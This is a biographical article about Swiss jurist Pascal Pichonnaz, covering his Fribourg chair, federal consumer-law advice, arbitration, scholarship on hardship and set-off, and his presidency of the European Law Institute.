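# Pascal Pichonnaz: Fribourg private law professor and President of the European Law Institute, 2021–2025

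## Who is Pascal Pichonnaz, and what offices has he held?

Pascal Pichonnaz (born 1967) is a Swiss jurist who holds the Chair for Private Law and Roman Law at the University of Fribourg. From September 2021 to September 2025 he was President of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent, membership-based body in Vienna that drafts model rules and advises on European law. In Switzerland he has worked mainly on contract law and consumer protection, both at the university and as an adviser to the federal government. He also decides commercial and sports disputes as an arbitrator. Most of the dates of his career come from his own *Curriculum Vitae*, which he last updated in April 2026.

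### Why one chair covers modern law and Roman law

Private law governs relations among private persons and firms, such as contracts, liability for harm, family and property. It covers a dispute between a buyer and a seller, for example, but not a dispute with the tax office. The Swiss statute most important to Pichonnaz's work is the Code of Obligations (CO), which contains the general law of contract and of liability for harm.

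The title of Pichonnaz's chair includes Roman law, although no Swiss court applies it as law in force. In an undated swissinfo.ch interview, *How ancient Rome influenced European law*, he said Swiss law faculties still make Roman law compulsory because it has shaped Western law so strongly and lawyers constantly refer to it. He said the Romans differed from other ancient lawmakers because they were the first to develop a real science of law, and he admired their ability to reduce a problem to a sentence or two and draw a rule from it.

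Some of those rules also survive. In Roman markets, the buyer of a defective slave or animal had one year to cancel the contract or demand a lower price. The emperor Justinian extended the principle to all contracts, and Swiss law adopted it. On this account, a Swiss customer who returns a faulty purchase during the warranty period is using a remedy that comes from Roman law.

His other example concerns a sick cow that infects the buyer's whole herd. Roman law, as he told it, made the seller liable for the damage if he knew of the illness. A professional seller who had done everything he could to make sure the animal was healthy was not liable, and neither was an amateur who knew nothing about cattle. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court later heard a very similar case, in which a dealer had sold six parrots to an aviary for 4,500 francs after quarantining them and guaranteeing their health. One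 bird carried a dormant virus that broke out only under stress. The aviary lost its birds and about two million francs.

The judges referred directly to Roman law but did not reach the Roman conclusion, which in Pichonnaz's view would have cleared the dealer. He suspected that they had misunderstood the Roman rule or had the insurance payout in mind. The case supports him only in part, since it shows that Swiss judges look to Roman law for guidance but are not obliged to follow it.

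Pichonnaz traces Roman law's route to Switzerland through Bologna, where scholars rediscovered Justinian's compilation at the end of the 11th century and Europe's first law faculty grew up around it. Historians have counted 225 Swiss students there between 1265 and 1300. A contributor to the University of Zurich's *Seismograph* (2026) argues instead that Switzerland never received Roman law and so never had a class of "learned judges". Swiss judges were magistrates chosen by voters or parliaments for a fixed term, and the law still doesn't require candidates for the Federal Supreme Court to have legal expertise.

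Both accounts can be right. The Zurich point is about who sat in court and on what authority, while Pichonnaz's is about where the content of the later codes came from, which the route through universities and foreign codes is enough to explain. This is also why comparative lawyers still teach Roman law. Gerkens (2025) opens *Comparative Law Syllabus*, a course text for students at Liège, with Roman legal history, arguing that many modern systems descend from it and that nobody can compare them well without it.

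### Training

Pichonnaz counts French and Swiss German as his mother tongues. He earned a bilingual law degree at Fribourg in 1991 and won the Frilex Award the same year. He then trained for two years at a Fribourg law firm and qualified as an attorney in 1994. He was also a judge at a military appellate court from 1991 to 2015.

Pichonnaz earned a Master of Laws (LL.M.) at the University of California at Berkeley in 1997. That year he also published his doctoral thesis, on contracts that become impossible or excessively burdensome to perform. Pierre Tercier and Peter Gauch examined it. The thesis won the Peter Jäggi and Walther Hug prizes in 1997, according to the University of Fribourg's *Liste publications* (2026), although Pichonnaz dates the doctorate to 1998.

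He spent the academic year 1997–1998 at the University of Regensburg with Reinhard Zimmermann, a German scholar who traces modern contract law back to its Roman sources. Pichonnaz took a similar approach in his later work. In his next thesis, he studied the history of set-off and its treatment across legal systems. Set-off cancels debts that two parties owe each other, so that only the balance remains due.

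That 736-page thesis was his habilitation, a second major thesis, written after the doctorate, that qualifies a scholar for a professorship in Switzerland and Germany. Fribourg accepted it in 2001 and gave him the right to teach private law, Roman law and comparative law. In 2002 he won the Premio Gérard Boulvert, an international prize for Roman law, and he has sat on its jury since 2010. He later went back to Berkeley and to Rome and Hamburg in 2005 for research, and to Stellenbosch in South Africa in 2010, according to Legal Anthology's *Pascal Pichonnaz, Editor and Author*.

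### The Fribourg chair

He began as a substitute professor in Lausanne in September 1999. In October 2000, before he finished his habilitation or very close to its completion, Fribourg appointed him associate professor and gave him the chair. He became full (ordinary) professor on 1 October 2001. The University of Fribourg's *Prof. Dr. Pascal Pichonnaz* and the European Law Institute's *Pascal Pichonnaz* both date the full professorship to 2000, probably because he has held the chair since then.

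Fribourg can still appoint law professors before they complete the habilitation. When the Etat du canton de Fribourg (2026) advertised a law professorship in March 2026, it offered candidates without the habilitation a junior grade until they obtained it. The University of Fribourg also expects new law professors to speak the second language at an intermediate level, or to reach that level within two years.

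Pichonnaz has taught Roman law, comparative law and European consumer law throughout his teaching career, and he taught family law until 2007. He began teaching contract law, the subject of much of his writing, only in 2006. More recently he has added courses on the legal framework of artificial intelligence.

He has held administrative posts at Fribourg for most of his time there. He was associate dean for international relations from 2004 to 2014 and dean of the law school from August 2014 to July 2017. He returned to the international post in August 2023. From 2007 to 2009 he presided over the body that represents all the university's professors. In 2008 he co-founded an LL.M. programme in cross-cultural business practice, and he is still its vice-president.

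When his deanship ended, he spent a year at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington (August 2017 to July 2018), his longest visiting post. He has also taught four times at the Center for Transnational Legal Studies in London and has been a regular guest at Paris Panthéon-Assas since 2008, most recently in January 2024. He has held shorter appointments in Santiago de Chile, Hong Kong, Istanbul and elsewhere. In July 2018 he was a general reporter at the world congress of comparative lawyers in Fukuoka, Japan.

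His university work led to his first international office, in the European Law Faculties Association, which brings together law schools across Europe on questions of legal education. Pichonnaz joined its board in 2005 and was its president in 2008–2009, a decade before he became an officer of the ELI.

### Consumer law and federal advice

Pichonnaz's public work on consumer protection goes back at least to a 2004 draft bill to revise the Consumer Information Act of 1990. The federal economics department commissioned him to draft it, according to a consultation paper on Demokratis, a site that collects such documents. Members of parliament and the Federal Consumer Commission had asked for changes to the Act. The commission wanted action against deception and on standard terms, which one party drafts in advance for many contracts and does not negotiate.

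The government sent the draft out for comment in April 2004 and closed the consultation that July. In its reply, *Revision des Bundesgesetzes über die Information und den Schutz der Konsumentinnen* (2004), the business federation economiesuisse called the text a preliminary draft by "Prof. Pichonnaz".

Pichonnaz later headed the Commission that had pressed for the revision. It is called the Commission fédérale de la consommation in French and the Eidgenössische Kommission für Konsumentenfragen in German. It has no power to make rules, but advises the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, by issuing recommendations under the Consumer Information Act. In May 2019, for example, it recommended transparent information about genome editing in plants (Commission fédérale de la consommation, 2019).

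Pichonnaz was vice-president of the Eidgenössische Kommission für Konsumentenfragen from 2012 to 2018. In its *Welttag der Konsumentenrechte 2015* (2015), he and the president at the time, Marlis Koller-Tumler, argued that after fifty years the Commission still had reason to go on showing the government how to improve consumers' legal protection, in the interest of the whole Swiss economy. In another Commission text for World Consumer Rights Day, *Welttag der Konsumentenrechte*, he wrote that Switzerland was lagging behind and should let people withdraw from online purchases, as the European Union did with a 14-day period. He signed both texts on the Commission's behalf, so they count as its positions as well as his.

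He dates his presidency of the Commission fédérale de la consommation from January 2019 to December 2023. He was only acting president for part of the first year, since he signed the *Recommandation CFC du 14 novembre 2019 relative à la protection des consommateurs* (2019) in that capacity. In it, the Commission asked for a study of whether the contract law in the Code of Obligations still protected consumers well enough on online platforms, with a comparison of the European Union, the United States and China. It also asked how to guarantee that every platform had a contact person, in Switzerland if possible, and a working procedure for disputes.

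At the last session of the 2020–2023 term, Pichonnaz told the members that they had met 22 times and been very active, and recalled their opinions, round tables and a meeting with their Belgian counterparts. The minutes give his own assessment of his term but don't show how much of the advice the government took (Commission fédérale de la consommation, 2024). Anne-Christine Fornage was chair by March 2026 (Eidgenössische Kommission für Konsumentenfragen, *290. Plenarsitzung*, 2026).

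Since November 2024 he has belonged to an expert group at the Federal Office of Justice that is revising the guarantee rights in sales contracts. These rights determine what a buyer can demand when goods are defective. His example of the Roman market comes from the same field, and of all his federal posts, this one is closest to the subjects of his chair.

He lists another federal task from November 2023, on an advisory committee for digital-friendly legislation, meaning law that people and authorities can easily apply digitally. His German description refers to a meeting of the "Digital Switzerland" advisory board on that theme, so the role may be smaller than a seat on a standing committee.

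Pichonnaz has represented Switzerland since September 2022 as a corresponding member of UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law. This intergovernmental organisation in Rome prepares conventions, model laws and principles that states or contracting parties can adopt. He takes part in several of its working groups, including one on investment contracts. The dates and descriptions of his UNIDROIT work and the two recent federal appointments come from his own curriculum vitae.

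### The jurists' society and the journals

Pichonnaz has been president of the Swiss Jurists Society since September 2024, after three years as its treasurer. The society dates from 1861, according to the title of its anniversary volume, *150 Jahre Schweizerischer Juristenverein (1861-2011)* (2011). According to the European Law Institute, of which the society is an institutional fellow, it works mainly through an annual congress, where members debate expert reports of 50 to 100 pages that the society publishes. The congress is meant for discussing what the law ought to be, and expressly not as further training for specialists. The society also helps pay for legal publications.

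His presidency began the month the congress met at his own university. Judges and professors spoke there about weighing competing interests in fields from migration law to standard terms, according to the programme in the Société suisse des juristes' *Schweizerischer Juristentag 2024, Freiburg* (2024).

Pichonnaz has also been editor-in-chief of the *Revue de droit suisse*, a general Swiss law journal, since 2018, and was on its board from 2004. The role gives him a say in which arguments reach the profession, though his influence there is harder to trace than in a signed recommendation. The May 2026 issue of the Schweizerische Juristen-Zeitung (2026) also lists him as one of its four editors and includes his article on gifts of land.

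### Arbitration

Pichonnaz sits as an arbitrator in commercial cases, for example under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. In arbitration, the parties agree to have one or more private arbitrators decide their dispute instead of a state court, usually under an institution's rules, and they accept the decision as binding. According to Legal Anthology, Pichonnaz's arbitration work has included construction disputes. He has also appeared as an expert witness in international proceedings.

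His own figures for this work do not agree. In the text of his curriculum vitae, Pichonnaz gives 56 appointments as president, sole arbitrator or co-arbitrator. The table at the end adds up to 63, without three further cases in which he was only secretary to the arbitrators:

| Role | Sport (CAS) | ICC | Swiss Chambers | Ad hoc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
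| Sole arbitrator | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Co-arbitrator | 18 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 34 |
| Total | 34 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 63 |

The totals in the text and the table probably differ because Pichonnaz kept the table up to date but left an older total in the text. New cases in the spring of 2026 cannot explain the difference. He dated the text 30 March and the table 15 April, but his copy on the sports court's website has a table dated 30 March with identical numbers. If the table is right, slightly more than half of his appointments have been in sport, and he sat as a co-arbitrator in more than half of all the cases.

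## What has he contributed to contract law and Roman law?

Much of Pichonnaz's scholarship is about what happens when a party can no longer perform an obligation, when performance costs far more than anyone planned, or when two parties owe each other money and disagree about how to settle. His two theses deal with these problems, and he has kept returning to them. His later work on standard terms and information duties is closer to his consumer work for the federal government.

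### Impossible and excessively costly performance

Pichonnaz's 1997 doctoral thesis, *Impossibilité et exorbitance*, is a 456-page study of obstacles to performance in Swiss law. According to his *List of Publications* (Pichonnaz, 2026), its two reference points are Article 119 of the Code of Obligations and Article 79 of the UN sales convention, which governs many cross-border sales between businesses.

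Under Article 119, a debt ends when circumstances for which the debtor is not responsible make performance impossible. The debtor then loses the right to the price and must return whatever the other side has paid. Under Article 79, a party owes no damages if it proves that an impediment beyond its control stopped it from performing, and that it could not reasonably have been expected to foresee, avoid or overcome that impediment. The other party keeps its other remedies, such as cancelling the contract where the convention allows it.

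If a dealer sells a particular antique table and lightning burns down the warehouse before delivery, nobody can deliver that table, so Article 119 releases the dealer. If instead a landslide closes the only road and the dealer would have to fly the table out at ten times the planned cost, delivery is still possible. This is hardship, the "exorbitance" of the thesis title, and it doesn't fit easily under a rule about impossibility.

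Swiss courts deal with hardship mainly through the *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, the idea that a contract binds the parties only as long as the circumstances behind it do not change fundamentally. According to Widmer Lüchinger in *Schicksal von Verträgen in Zeiten der Pandemie*, the Federal Supreme Court required in 2001 that the change occur after the contract was made, be neither foreseeable nor avoidable, and seriously upset the balance between what each side gives and gets. A party that has already performed without reservation cannot invoke the doctrine.

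The Swiss and international texts may also differ less than their wording suggests. In a later thesis on the debtor's liability, *Responsabilité du débiteur*, Donatiello (2010) found that the two systems are not fundamentally incompatible once one considers the reasons behind each.

Pichonnaz returned to hardship in 2009 with an article on the clausula and the changing role of the judge, which also appeared in English and Bulgarian. He wrote the sections on force majeure and set-off for the second edition (2015) of the Oxford commentary on the UNIDROIT contract principles, which are model rules for international commercial contracts. Both topics are close to the subjects of his two theses.

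### Contract law in the pandemic

Hardship doctrine is designed for a judge ruling on a single contract. When the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted a very large number of contracts at once in 2020, Pichonnaz wrote an article proposing what he called an extraordinary contract law. The article appeared in a special issue of the *Revue de droit suisse* that he edited, and in Bulgarian a year later.

The Swiss government had taken many measures against the virus, but none aimed specifically at the economic balance between contracting parties. In the abstract of *Extraordinary Contract Law or How to Settle Contractual Problems During a Pandemic* (2021), Pichonnaz gave two reasons for not leaving the matter to the rules on unforeseeability: case-by-case answers to a systemic problem were partly unsatisfactory, and a flood of individual lawsuits could overburden the courts.

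His first remedy was a duty to renegotiate, which he based on good faith in business. He also wanted group settlements that would be "relatively binding" for the contracting parties and, as a last resort, solutions imposed by the authorities. He justified these steps by treating a contract as a continuing relationship with an element of solidarity, rather than as a single exchange that fixes each side's risks for good.

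He also wanted the duty to renegotiate to be dynamic and to draw on historical experience. He probably had in mind *remissio mercedis*, which is among the article's keywords. Under this Roman rule, a tenant farmer could get a rent reduction after a disastrous harvest, but the landlord could reclaim it if later years were plentiful. The loss could therefore shift between the parties as circumstances changed, which a one-off adjustment by a judge does not allow.

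In *Les contrats de la construction en temps de crise*, Pichonnaz and Nussbaumer warned against applying the clausula hastily to construction contracts. They argued that the contract, including its standard terms, should be examined before asking what was unforeseeable. Noting that contractors are not epidemiologists, they defined unforeseeability from the contractor's point of view. The test is whether the contractor could have predicted how events would affect the particular job.

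Their answers depended heavily on whether the parties had adopted SIA 118, a widely used set of standard conditions for building work in Switzerland:

| Event | Code of Obligations | SIA 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene rules slow the work | The contractor bears the delay and, under a fixed price, the extra cost, unless a court adjusts the price under Article 373(2) | The client bears the delay and the cost of speeding the work up |
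| A canton closes all building sites | Obligations are suspended; a price adjustment is possible | Obligations are suspended; the client bears the extra cost |

They relied on a 1918 Federal Supreme Court decision for the suspension. They treated a site differently if the authorities had closed it because the contractor broke the hygiene rules, since the contractor was then at fault. They applied the same distinction to hired equipment, so a general closure reduced the rent but a closure for breaking the rules did not.

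Even so, Pichonnaz and Nussbaumer found separate answers of this kind unsatisfactory. They proposed "semi-hard" collective negotiations among builders, engineers, public clients, consumer organisations and economiesuisse. These would apply a formula to the losses and suspend limitation periods during the talks.

The ordinary rules gave some protection. GTAI, the German trade and investment agency, pointed out that a Swiss creditor could withdraw from a contract over late performance even if the debtor was not at fault, while a debtor who proved the absence of fault owed no damages. Pandemic restrictions would often supply that proof. But these rules only decide whether the contract survives and whether someone pays damages, not how to divide a loss that neither party caused. Pichonnaz wanted to fill that gap.

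In *The law of contracts in the age of the coronavirus pandemic*, Jentsch (2020) started from the principle that parties must keep their agreements, at least as long as performance is possible and circumstances have not changed fundamentally. Jentsch also asked whether Switzerland needed an extraordinary contract law, and in the journal version criticized how legislators, judges and governments were eroding that principle.

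A serious objection to group settlements is that a firm may have paid a higher price precisely so that the other side would carry the risk, and a collective formula could undo that bargain. Pichonnaz and Nussbaumer answered only part of this objection, by proposing that the negotiators take partial account of the individual contracts. The case for their approach is strongest where the contracts don't address the risk and the losses are similar, and much weaker where the parties had clearly allocated the risk. Pichonnaz also co-wrote the European Law Institute's principles for the COVID-19 crisis.

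### Set-off and the moment at which it takes effect

Pichonnaz's habilitation, *La compensation* (2001), is about set-off that one party can use without the other's agreement. If A owes B 100 and B owes A 60, A can declare set-off and pay 40. The difficult question is whether the 60 is cancelled on the day of A's declaration or on the earlier day when A and B first owed each other money.

Suppose both debts fall due on 1 January. A's carries 5% interest and B's carries none. A declares set-off at the end of the year.

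| | Effect from 1 January | Effect from the declaration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interest A owes for the year | 2 (5% of 40) | 5 (5% of 100) |
| What A still has to pay | 42 | 45 |

The difference of 3 is one year's interest on the 60. If both debts carried the same rate, A would also be owed 3 in interest and the difference would disappear. The date therefore matters most when only one side is in default or when the rates differ.

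Swiss law gives set-off retroactive effect. Under Article 124 of the Code of Obligations, a debtor has to declare set-off, but the debts then count as cancelled from the moment they could first have been set off. In *Set-off (compensatio)* (2005), Pichonnaz called this effect "problematic". He described as "rather convincing" the solution in the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules by European academics. Under the Principles, one party also has to give notice, but set-off takes effect only from that notice.

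He had already traced the history of this rule from Roman law to the new Dutch Civil Code in *The retroactive effect of set-off (Compensatio)* (2000). That history matters because the usual justification for retroactivity rests on a misreading of Roman texts.

Classical Roman law had four separate cases of set-off, each tied to a type of lawsuit, and no single institution covering them all. In actions based on good faith, the judge could take the defendant's counterclaim into account. In stricter actions, the defendant could eventually plead fraud, under a ruling by the emperor Marcus Aurelius that *Estudios sobre principios generales y derecho romano* quotes from Justinian's *Institutes*. The other two cases concerned bankers and buyers of bankrupt estates.

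In an example from the jurist Gaius, a banker who owes Titius 10,000 sesterces and is owed 20,000 by him must sue for the balance of 10,000. If he asks for more, he loses the whole case. The buyer of a bankrupt estate runs no such risk, because the judge makes the deduction at the end. That deduction can also cover debts of a different kind or debts not yet due, whereas the banker must offset only debts that are already due and of the same kind, such as money against money or grain against grain. Pichonnaz has written separate articles on the banker and on the passage in Gaius that compares the two cases.

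The banker's set-off happened *ipso iure*, by operation of law. Zimmermann (2012) explains in *Set-Off* that this meant only that the formula under which the banker sued required him, not the judge, to reduce his claim. Medieval scholars took the phrase to mean that debts cancel each other automatically, and French law put that idea into its civil code. Nineteenth-century German lawyers required a declaration but treated it as retroactive so that it would still fit the supposed Roman rule. Pichonnaz traced the phrase "from Rome to Bologna" in a 2002 article of that title.

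The misreading explains where the rule came from but doesn't show that the rule is bad. The practical argument against retroactive set-off is stronger. Zimmermann points out that a party entitled to set-off can give notice at any time, so the law has little reason to protect one who waits. Retroactivity even helps a party use an expired claim. In Switzerland, A can still set off an old claim against B if the two already owed each other before the limitation period ran out. A legal system can also manage without retroactivity, as in the Scandinavian countries, where set-off takes effect only from the declaration onwards.

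European laws have moved closer together on how set-off comes about. Despite the wording of their code, French courts and writers came to give decisive weight to one party's wish to set off. Zimmermann describes the result with Pichonnaz's phrase *convergence avancée* (advanced convergence). Zimmermann knew Pichonnaz, who had worked on set-off as his guest in Regensburg, but the evidence for the convergence comes from national codes and case law.

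*La compensation*, Pichonnaz's book on set-off, drew reviews from scholars in Italy, Austria, Switzerland and Germany. He also lists the same four reviews under his doctoral thesis, probably by mistake, since Garbarino's review is about the set-off book and the others date from 2004 and 2010, long after the doctorate. Jean-Philippe Dunand, one of the reviewers, published a dictionary of Roman law with Pichonnaz two years after his review. In 2023 Pichonnaz wrote the 44-page chapter on *compensatio* for a large German handbook of Roman private law.

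### Set-off in international disputes

Pichonnaz moved from history to practice in *Set-Off in Arbitration and Commercial Transactions* (Oxford, 2014), which he wrote with Louise Gullifer, then a professor of commercial law at Oxford. The book covers arbitration rules, choice of law, and insolvency. According to the publisher's description at Better Read, a bookseller, it offers common lawyers practical solutions under the major civil law systems, and civil lawyers practical solutions under the common law. They need such a guide partly because the UN sales convention (CISG) does not explicitly address set-off, according to Opinion No 18 of the CISG Advisory Council, a group of experts on the convention.

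Arbitration raises a particular problem when the defendant relies on a claim from a different contract. The parties have agreed to submit one particular dispute to the arbitrators, and the other claim may belong before another court or tribunal. In an interview with OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, Pichonnaz said that arbitrators and courts used to be very reluctant to take such claims into account, but that the newer trend was broadly to allow it. He mentioned the Swiss arbitration rules as especially open.

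The argument for the trend is that set-off is a kind of payment, and the law should make payment easy. The argument against it is that the other party never agreed to let these arbitrators decide the second claim. Pichonnaz accepted limits where a claim belongs before a specialised court, such as a labour tribunal. He also said that many awards are unpublished, so it is hard to tell how consistently arbitrators follow the trend.

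In insolvency, set-off is worth much more. Suppose a solvent firm owes a bankrupt firm 100 and is owed 60 in return, and ordinary creditors will receive 10% of their claims. Without set-off, the solvent firm pays 100 and gets back 6, for a net cost of 94. With set-off, it pays 40. Pichonnaz described why this attracts the creditor. Zimmermann doubts that the law should grant the advantage, because the other creditors must share a smaller estate and could not easily have known about the advantage.

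### Prices, information and liability clauses

Pichonnaz and Yeşim Atamer edited *Control of Price Related Terms in Standard Form Contracts* (2019), a 758-page comparative volume. It opens with their general report from the Fukuoka congress. A later version of the report also covers price control outside the courts.

The subject is awkward because lawyers usually leave prices to the market. Under the EU directive on unfair terms, courts don't review whether the main price is adequate if the term is plain and intelligible. But a customer who compares the monthly fee of two bank accounts may never look at the charge for a replacement card or the clause that lets the bank raise its fees, so competition puts less pressure on such terms. Courts that review all of them come close to setting prices, but without any review a firm can advertise a low price and make its money from charges in the small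 print.

Switzerland's main provision on standard terms is Article 8 of the Unfair Competition Act, which since 2012 has protected consumers against terms that put them at a significant and unjustified disadvantage. Pichonnaz wrote a 50-page commentary on it. Before parliament adopted the 2012 version, he and Anne-Christine Fornage, who later headed the federal consumer commission, published an article on the draft. In the subtitle, they called the draft an appropriate solution to the difficulty of negotiating standard terms.

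Two of Pichonnaz's texts from 2023 concern duties to inform the other party before or when a contract is made. One is a chapter on how these duties have changed in European consumer law. The other, *Informed Consumer or Informed Parties*, discusses a general duty to inform. Under consumer law, such duties depend on whether the buyer is a consumer. A baker who orders an oven for the shop usually gets none of the information that the same baker would get when buying one for home, although the gap in knowledge between baker and seller may be just as wide. A general duty would remove this inconsistency, but it would also burden dealings between firms that can look after themselves.

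In 2007 he had already asked whether consumer contracts form a category of their own or express a principle that applies to all structurally unequal contracts. The title of a piece he published in 2011 states that a "consumer" need not be a natural person.

His 2024 article in the *Journal of European Tort Law* is about how contractual limits on liability affect tort claims, which are claims for harm that do not depend on a contract. Suppose a warehouse contract caps liability at 10,000 francs, and a careless employee destroys goods worth 50,000. The owner may have a claim in contract and another in tort. If the cap covers only the contract claim, the owner can avoid it by suing in tort, and the warehouse has gained little from negotiating it. Extending the cap to tort, however, lets the parties bargain away protection that the general law gives to everyone's property. In either case, Swiss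 law does not allow anyone to exclude liability in advance for intent or gross negligence.

### Textbooks and commentaries

Swiss law students and practitioners are more likely to know Pichonnaz through his reference works. *Le droit des obligations*, which he writes with Pierre Tercier, is a 552-page textbook on the general law of obligations that reached its seventh edition in 2024. A Turkish version with Murat Develioglu has had two editions. It has a practical use because Turkey adopted Swiss civil law in 1926 and the two countries still share many provisions.

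Pichonnaz's *Les fondements romains du droit privé* (2009, second edition 2020) covers the Roman foundations of private law in about 700 pages. He and Dunand wrote a dictionary of Roman law, which also exists in Bulgarian.

The *Commentaire romand* is a French-language series that explains Swiss statutes article by article for working lawyers and judges. Pichonnaz has written the sections on limitation periods and conditional obligations in the volume on the Code of Obligations since 2003. In the third edition, the section on limitation periods takes up more than 160 pages. He also co-edits the volumes on the Civil Code, where he comments on maintenance and pensions after divorce. He produced the volume on unfair competition with Vincent Martenet.

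From 2008 to 2025 he also published an annual survey of new developments in the general part of the law of obligations, in recent years usually with a junior co-author. Practitioners can use it to check what has changed since the last edition of the textbook.

### How he uses history

Pichonnaz asked in the title of a short 2025 essay whether Roman law has a future. He had earlier told OUPblog that national rules on set-off grew out of either Roman law or the peculiarities of the common law, and that understanding this evolution helps lawyers to "get rid of old ideas when necessary" and design rules for modern needs. On this view, a Roman origin does not justify keeping a rule. He follows the same method in his criticism of retroactive set-off.

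He has also used legal history as a source of ideas. The parrot case, in which he thought the Roman rule would have cleared the dealer, led to several articles on how far a seller should answer for losses beyond the defective goods themselves. In the pandemic article he looked to history for ways to rebalance a contract over time. This approach gives the author some freedom to decide which Roman rules are obsolete and which are still useful. Each choice needs a modern argument, which he and Zimmermann had in the case of set-off.

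Pichonnaz is similarly flexible about reading statutes. In *Challenging Textual Interpretation in Multilingual Legal Systems* (2023), he defended the Swiss "pragmatic pluralism" of methods, in which judges weigh a provision's wording, history, structure and purpose without a fixed order of priority. The German, French and Italian versions of Swiss federal statutes have equal authority, so when they differ, a judge who looks only at the text cannot choose among them.

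## How did he rise in the European Law Institute, and what did he do as its president?

Pichonnaz's comparative work on contract law suited the European Law Institute, which writes rules for countries with different legal traditions. The institute began in June 2011 and was modelled on the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and professors. American courts often cite the American institute's summaries of the law. The European institute is a non-profit association under Belgian law, according to UIHJ's *Opening of the European Law Institute in Vienna, Austria*. The UIHJ, the international union of judicial officers such as bailiffs, was one of the founding members.

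In 2024 the European Law Institute (ELI) had 1,695 individual members and 162 institutional ones, including the European Parliament, the EU's Court of Justice and several supreme courts, according to its *ELI Activity Report 2024* (2024). The members elect up to 56 people to the Council, which adopts projects, approves the budget and elects the seven-member Executive Committee. That committee includes the president and handles general administration.

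### How an idea becomes an ELI text

Under the European Law Institute's *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024), a project normally goes through six steps:

1. The Executive Committee picks a topic and looks for Reporters, the people who will write the text.
2. The prospective Reporters submit a proposal and a feasibility study, with an outline of the rules and a sample of them.
3. The Council hears the Reporters and then adopts the project, asks for a better proposal or refuses.
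4. The Reporters write the draft while an advisory committee of experts comments. Two or three Council members on that committee act as Assessors, who review the quality of the work and report on it separately. Any individual ELI member can join a second, consultative committee.
5. The draft goes through three versions. The participants examine the first provision by provision, the Council comments on the second, and it votes on the third. It can also approve a text on condition that the Reporters make agreed changes.
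6. The Fellows, who are the voting members, have at least three weeks to accept or reject the whole text. They cannot amend it.

Projects that the Reporters plan to finish within a year also have an accelerated procedure, in which the Council's vote is enough. The ordinary final vote can be quick too. For example, the Council approved guidelines on cross-border family and succession matters on 30 June 2025, and the members approved them on 5 August, according to CODEFS's *Guidelines*.

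The ELI is a private association, so its model rules become law only if a parliament or another lawmaker enacts them. They can still have influence because they save work. A ministry that needs a statute on a new subject can borrow clauses that lawyers from many countries have already debated, and a judge without a clear precedent can see how those lawyers solved the problem. One Reporter on each ELI project is also responsible for encouraging lawmakers and others to use the result.

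### His path to the presidency

Pichonnaz joined the Council in 2017 and became a vice-president in 2019, under President Christiane Wendehorst. On 11 February 2021 the Council elected him to succeed her "with an overwhelming majority", according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Council Elects Next ELI President, Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2021). Wendehorst was finishing her second consecutive term, and the statute did not let her stand again. All four officers the Council chose that day already sat on the Executive Committee. Zimmermann, Pichonnaz's former host in Regensburg, oversaw the election as speaker of the Senate, the ELI's advisory body.

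He took office on 15 September 2021. In February 2023 the Council unanimously re-elected him to a second two-year term starting that September, according to the European Law Institute's *2023 Executive Committee Elections* (2023).

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a law professor at Carlos III University in Madrid, succeeded Pichonnaz in September 2025. Orlando's *Pietro Sirena Is the New Vice-President of ELI* names her and three other new officers, all of whom had served on Pichonnaz's Executive Committee, so the leadership again passed to insiders. According to the European Law Institute's *Minutes of the Council Meeting of 23 September 2025* (2025), the handover took place partway through the meeting. Pichonnaz briefed the new Council members while votes for the remaining committee seats were being counted, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell closed the meeting as president.

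### The COVID-19 Principles

Pichonnaz's clearest authorship at the ELI predates his presidency. In the spring of 2020, the Executive Committee drafted principles to guide European states through the pandemic. *Les Principes ELI pour la crise du COVID-19* (Pichonnaz, 2020) lists the committee's seven members, including Pichonnaz as second vice-president. He and Margaux Schroeter translated the principles into French for the *Revue de droit suisse*.

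The Council adopted the 15 principles on 27 April 2020 and added two more a year later, on restrictions for people who pose a low risk of infection and on the fair distribution of vaccines, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Principles for the COVID-19 Crisis*. Most of the principles concern public law, such as those that parliaments should keep control of emergency powers and that courts should go on hearing urgent cases.

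Principle 13 is the one closest to Pichonnaz's own field. It covers force majeure, an outside event that prevents performance, and hardship. The consolidated text, the European Law Institute's *ELI Principles for the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021), has three paragraphs on the subject:

- If the pandemic or a government measure prevents performance, as when a band cannot play because the concert halls are closed, states should make sure that their existing law on impossibility or force majeure works and gives reasonable results.
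- If performance has become excessively difficult, for instance because a supplier's costs have tripled, states should ensure that the parties renegotiate in good faith, even if neither the contract nor a statute requires it.
- The loss from a disrupted contract, such as a cancelled trip, should not fall on one party alone, and especially not on a consumer or a small business.

The duty to renegotiate and the appeal to solidarity reappear in his article on extraordinary contract law. This suggests that he contributed to Principle 13, but he was not the only contract lawyer on the committee. Three of its other members, Denis Philippe, Pietro Sirena and Fryderyk Zoll, discussed the same doctrines with him at a webinar he chaired on 7 May 2020, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Hardship & Force Majeure* (2020).

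The principle fits some legal systems badly. Beale, in *ELI Webinar on Hardship & Force Majeure*, pointed out that English law has no general doctrine of force majeure and does not adjust or end a contract because of hardship. It has only "frustration", which ends a contract automatically if performance becomes impossible through an unforeseeable event that is neither party's fault and whose risk the contract does not allocate. Frustration does not help an English supplier whose costs have tripled. England would therefore need new legislation to adopt the second paragraph.

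Principle 13 also does not specify what happens when the talks fail. A party that profits from the contract as it stands can attend the meeting and refuse every offer. In his article, Pichonnaz went further and accepted solutions imposed by the authorities as a last resort.

### Priorities and outside relations

One of his first decisions as president was to make his predecessor, Wendehorst, the ELI's first Scientific Director. The European Law Institute's *Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2021) record his first report to the Council, in which he said that Wendehorst had already met the Reporters or proposers of almost every current and prospective project. The appointment gave the new leadership an experienced editor and kept Wendehorst close to the drafting.

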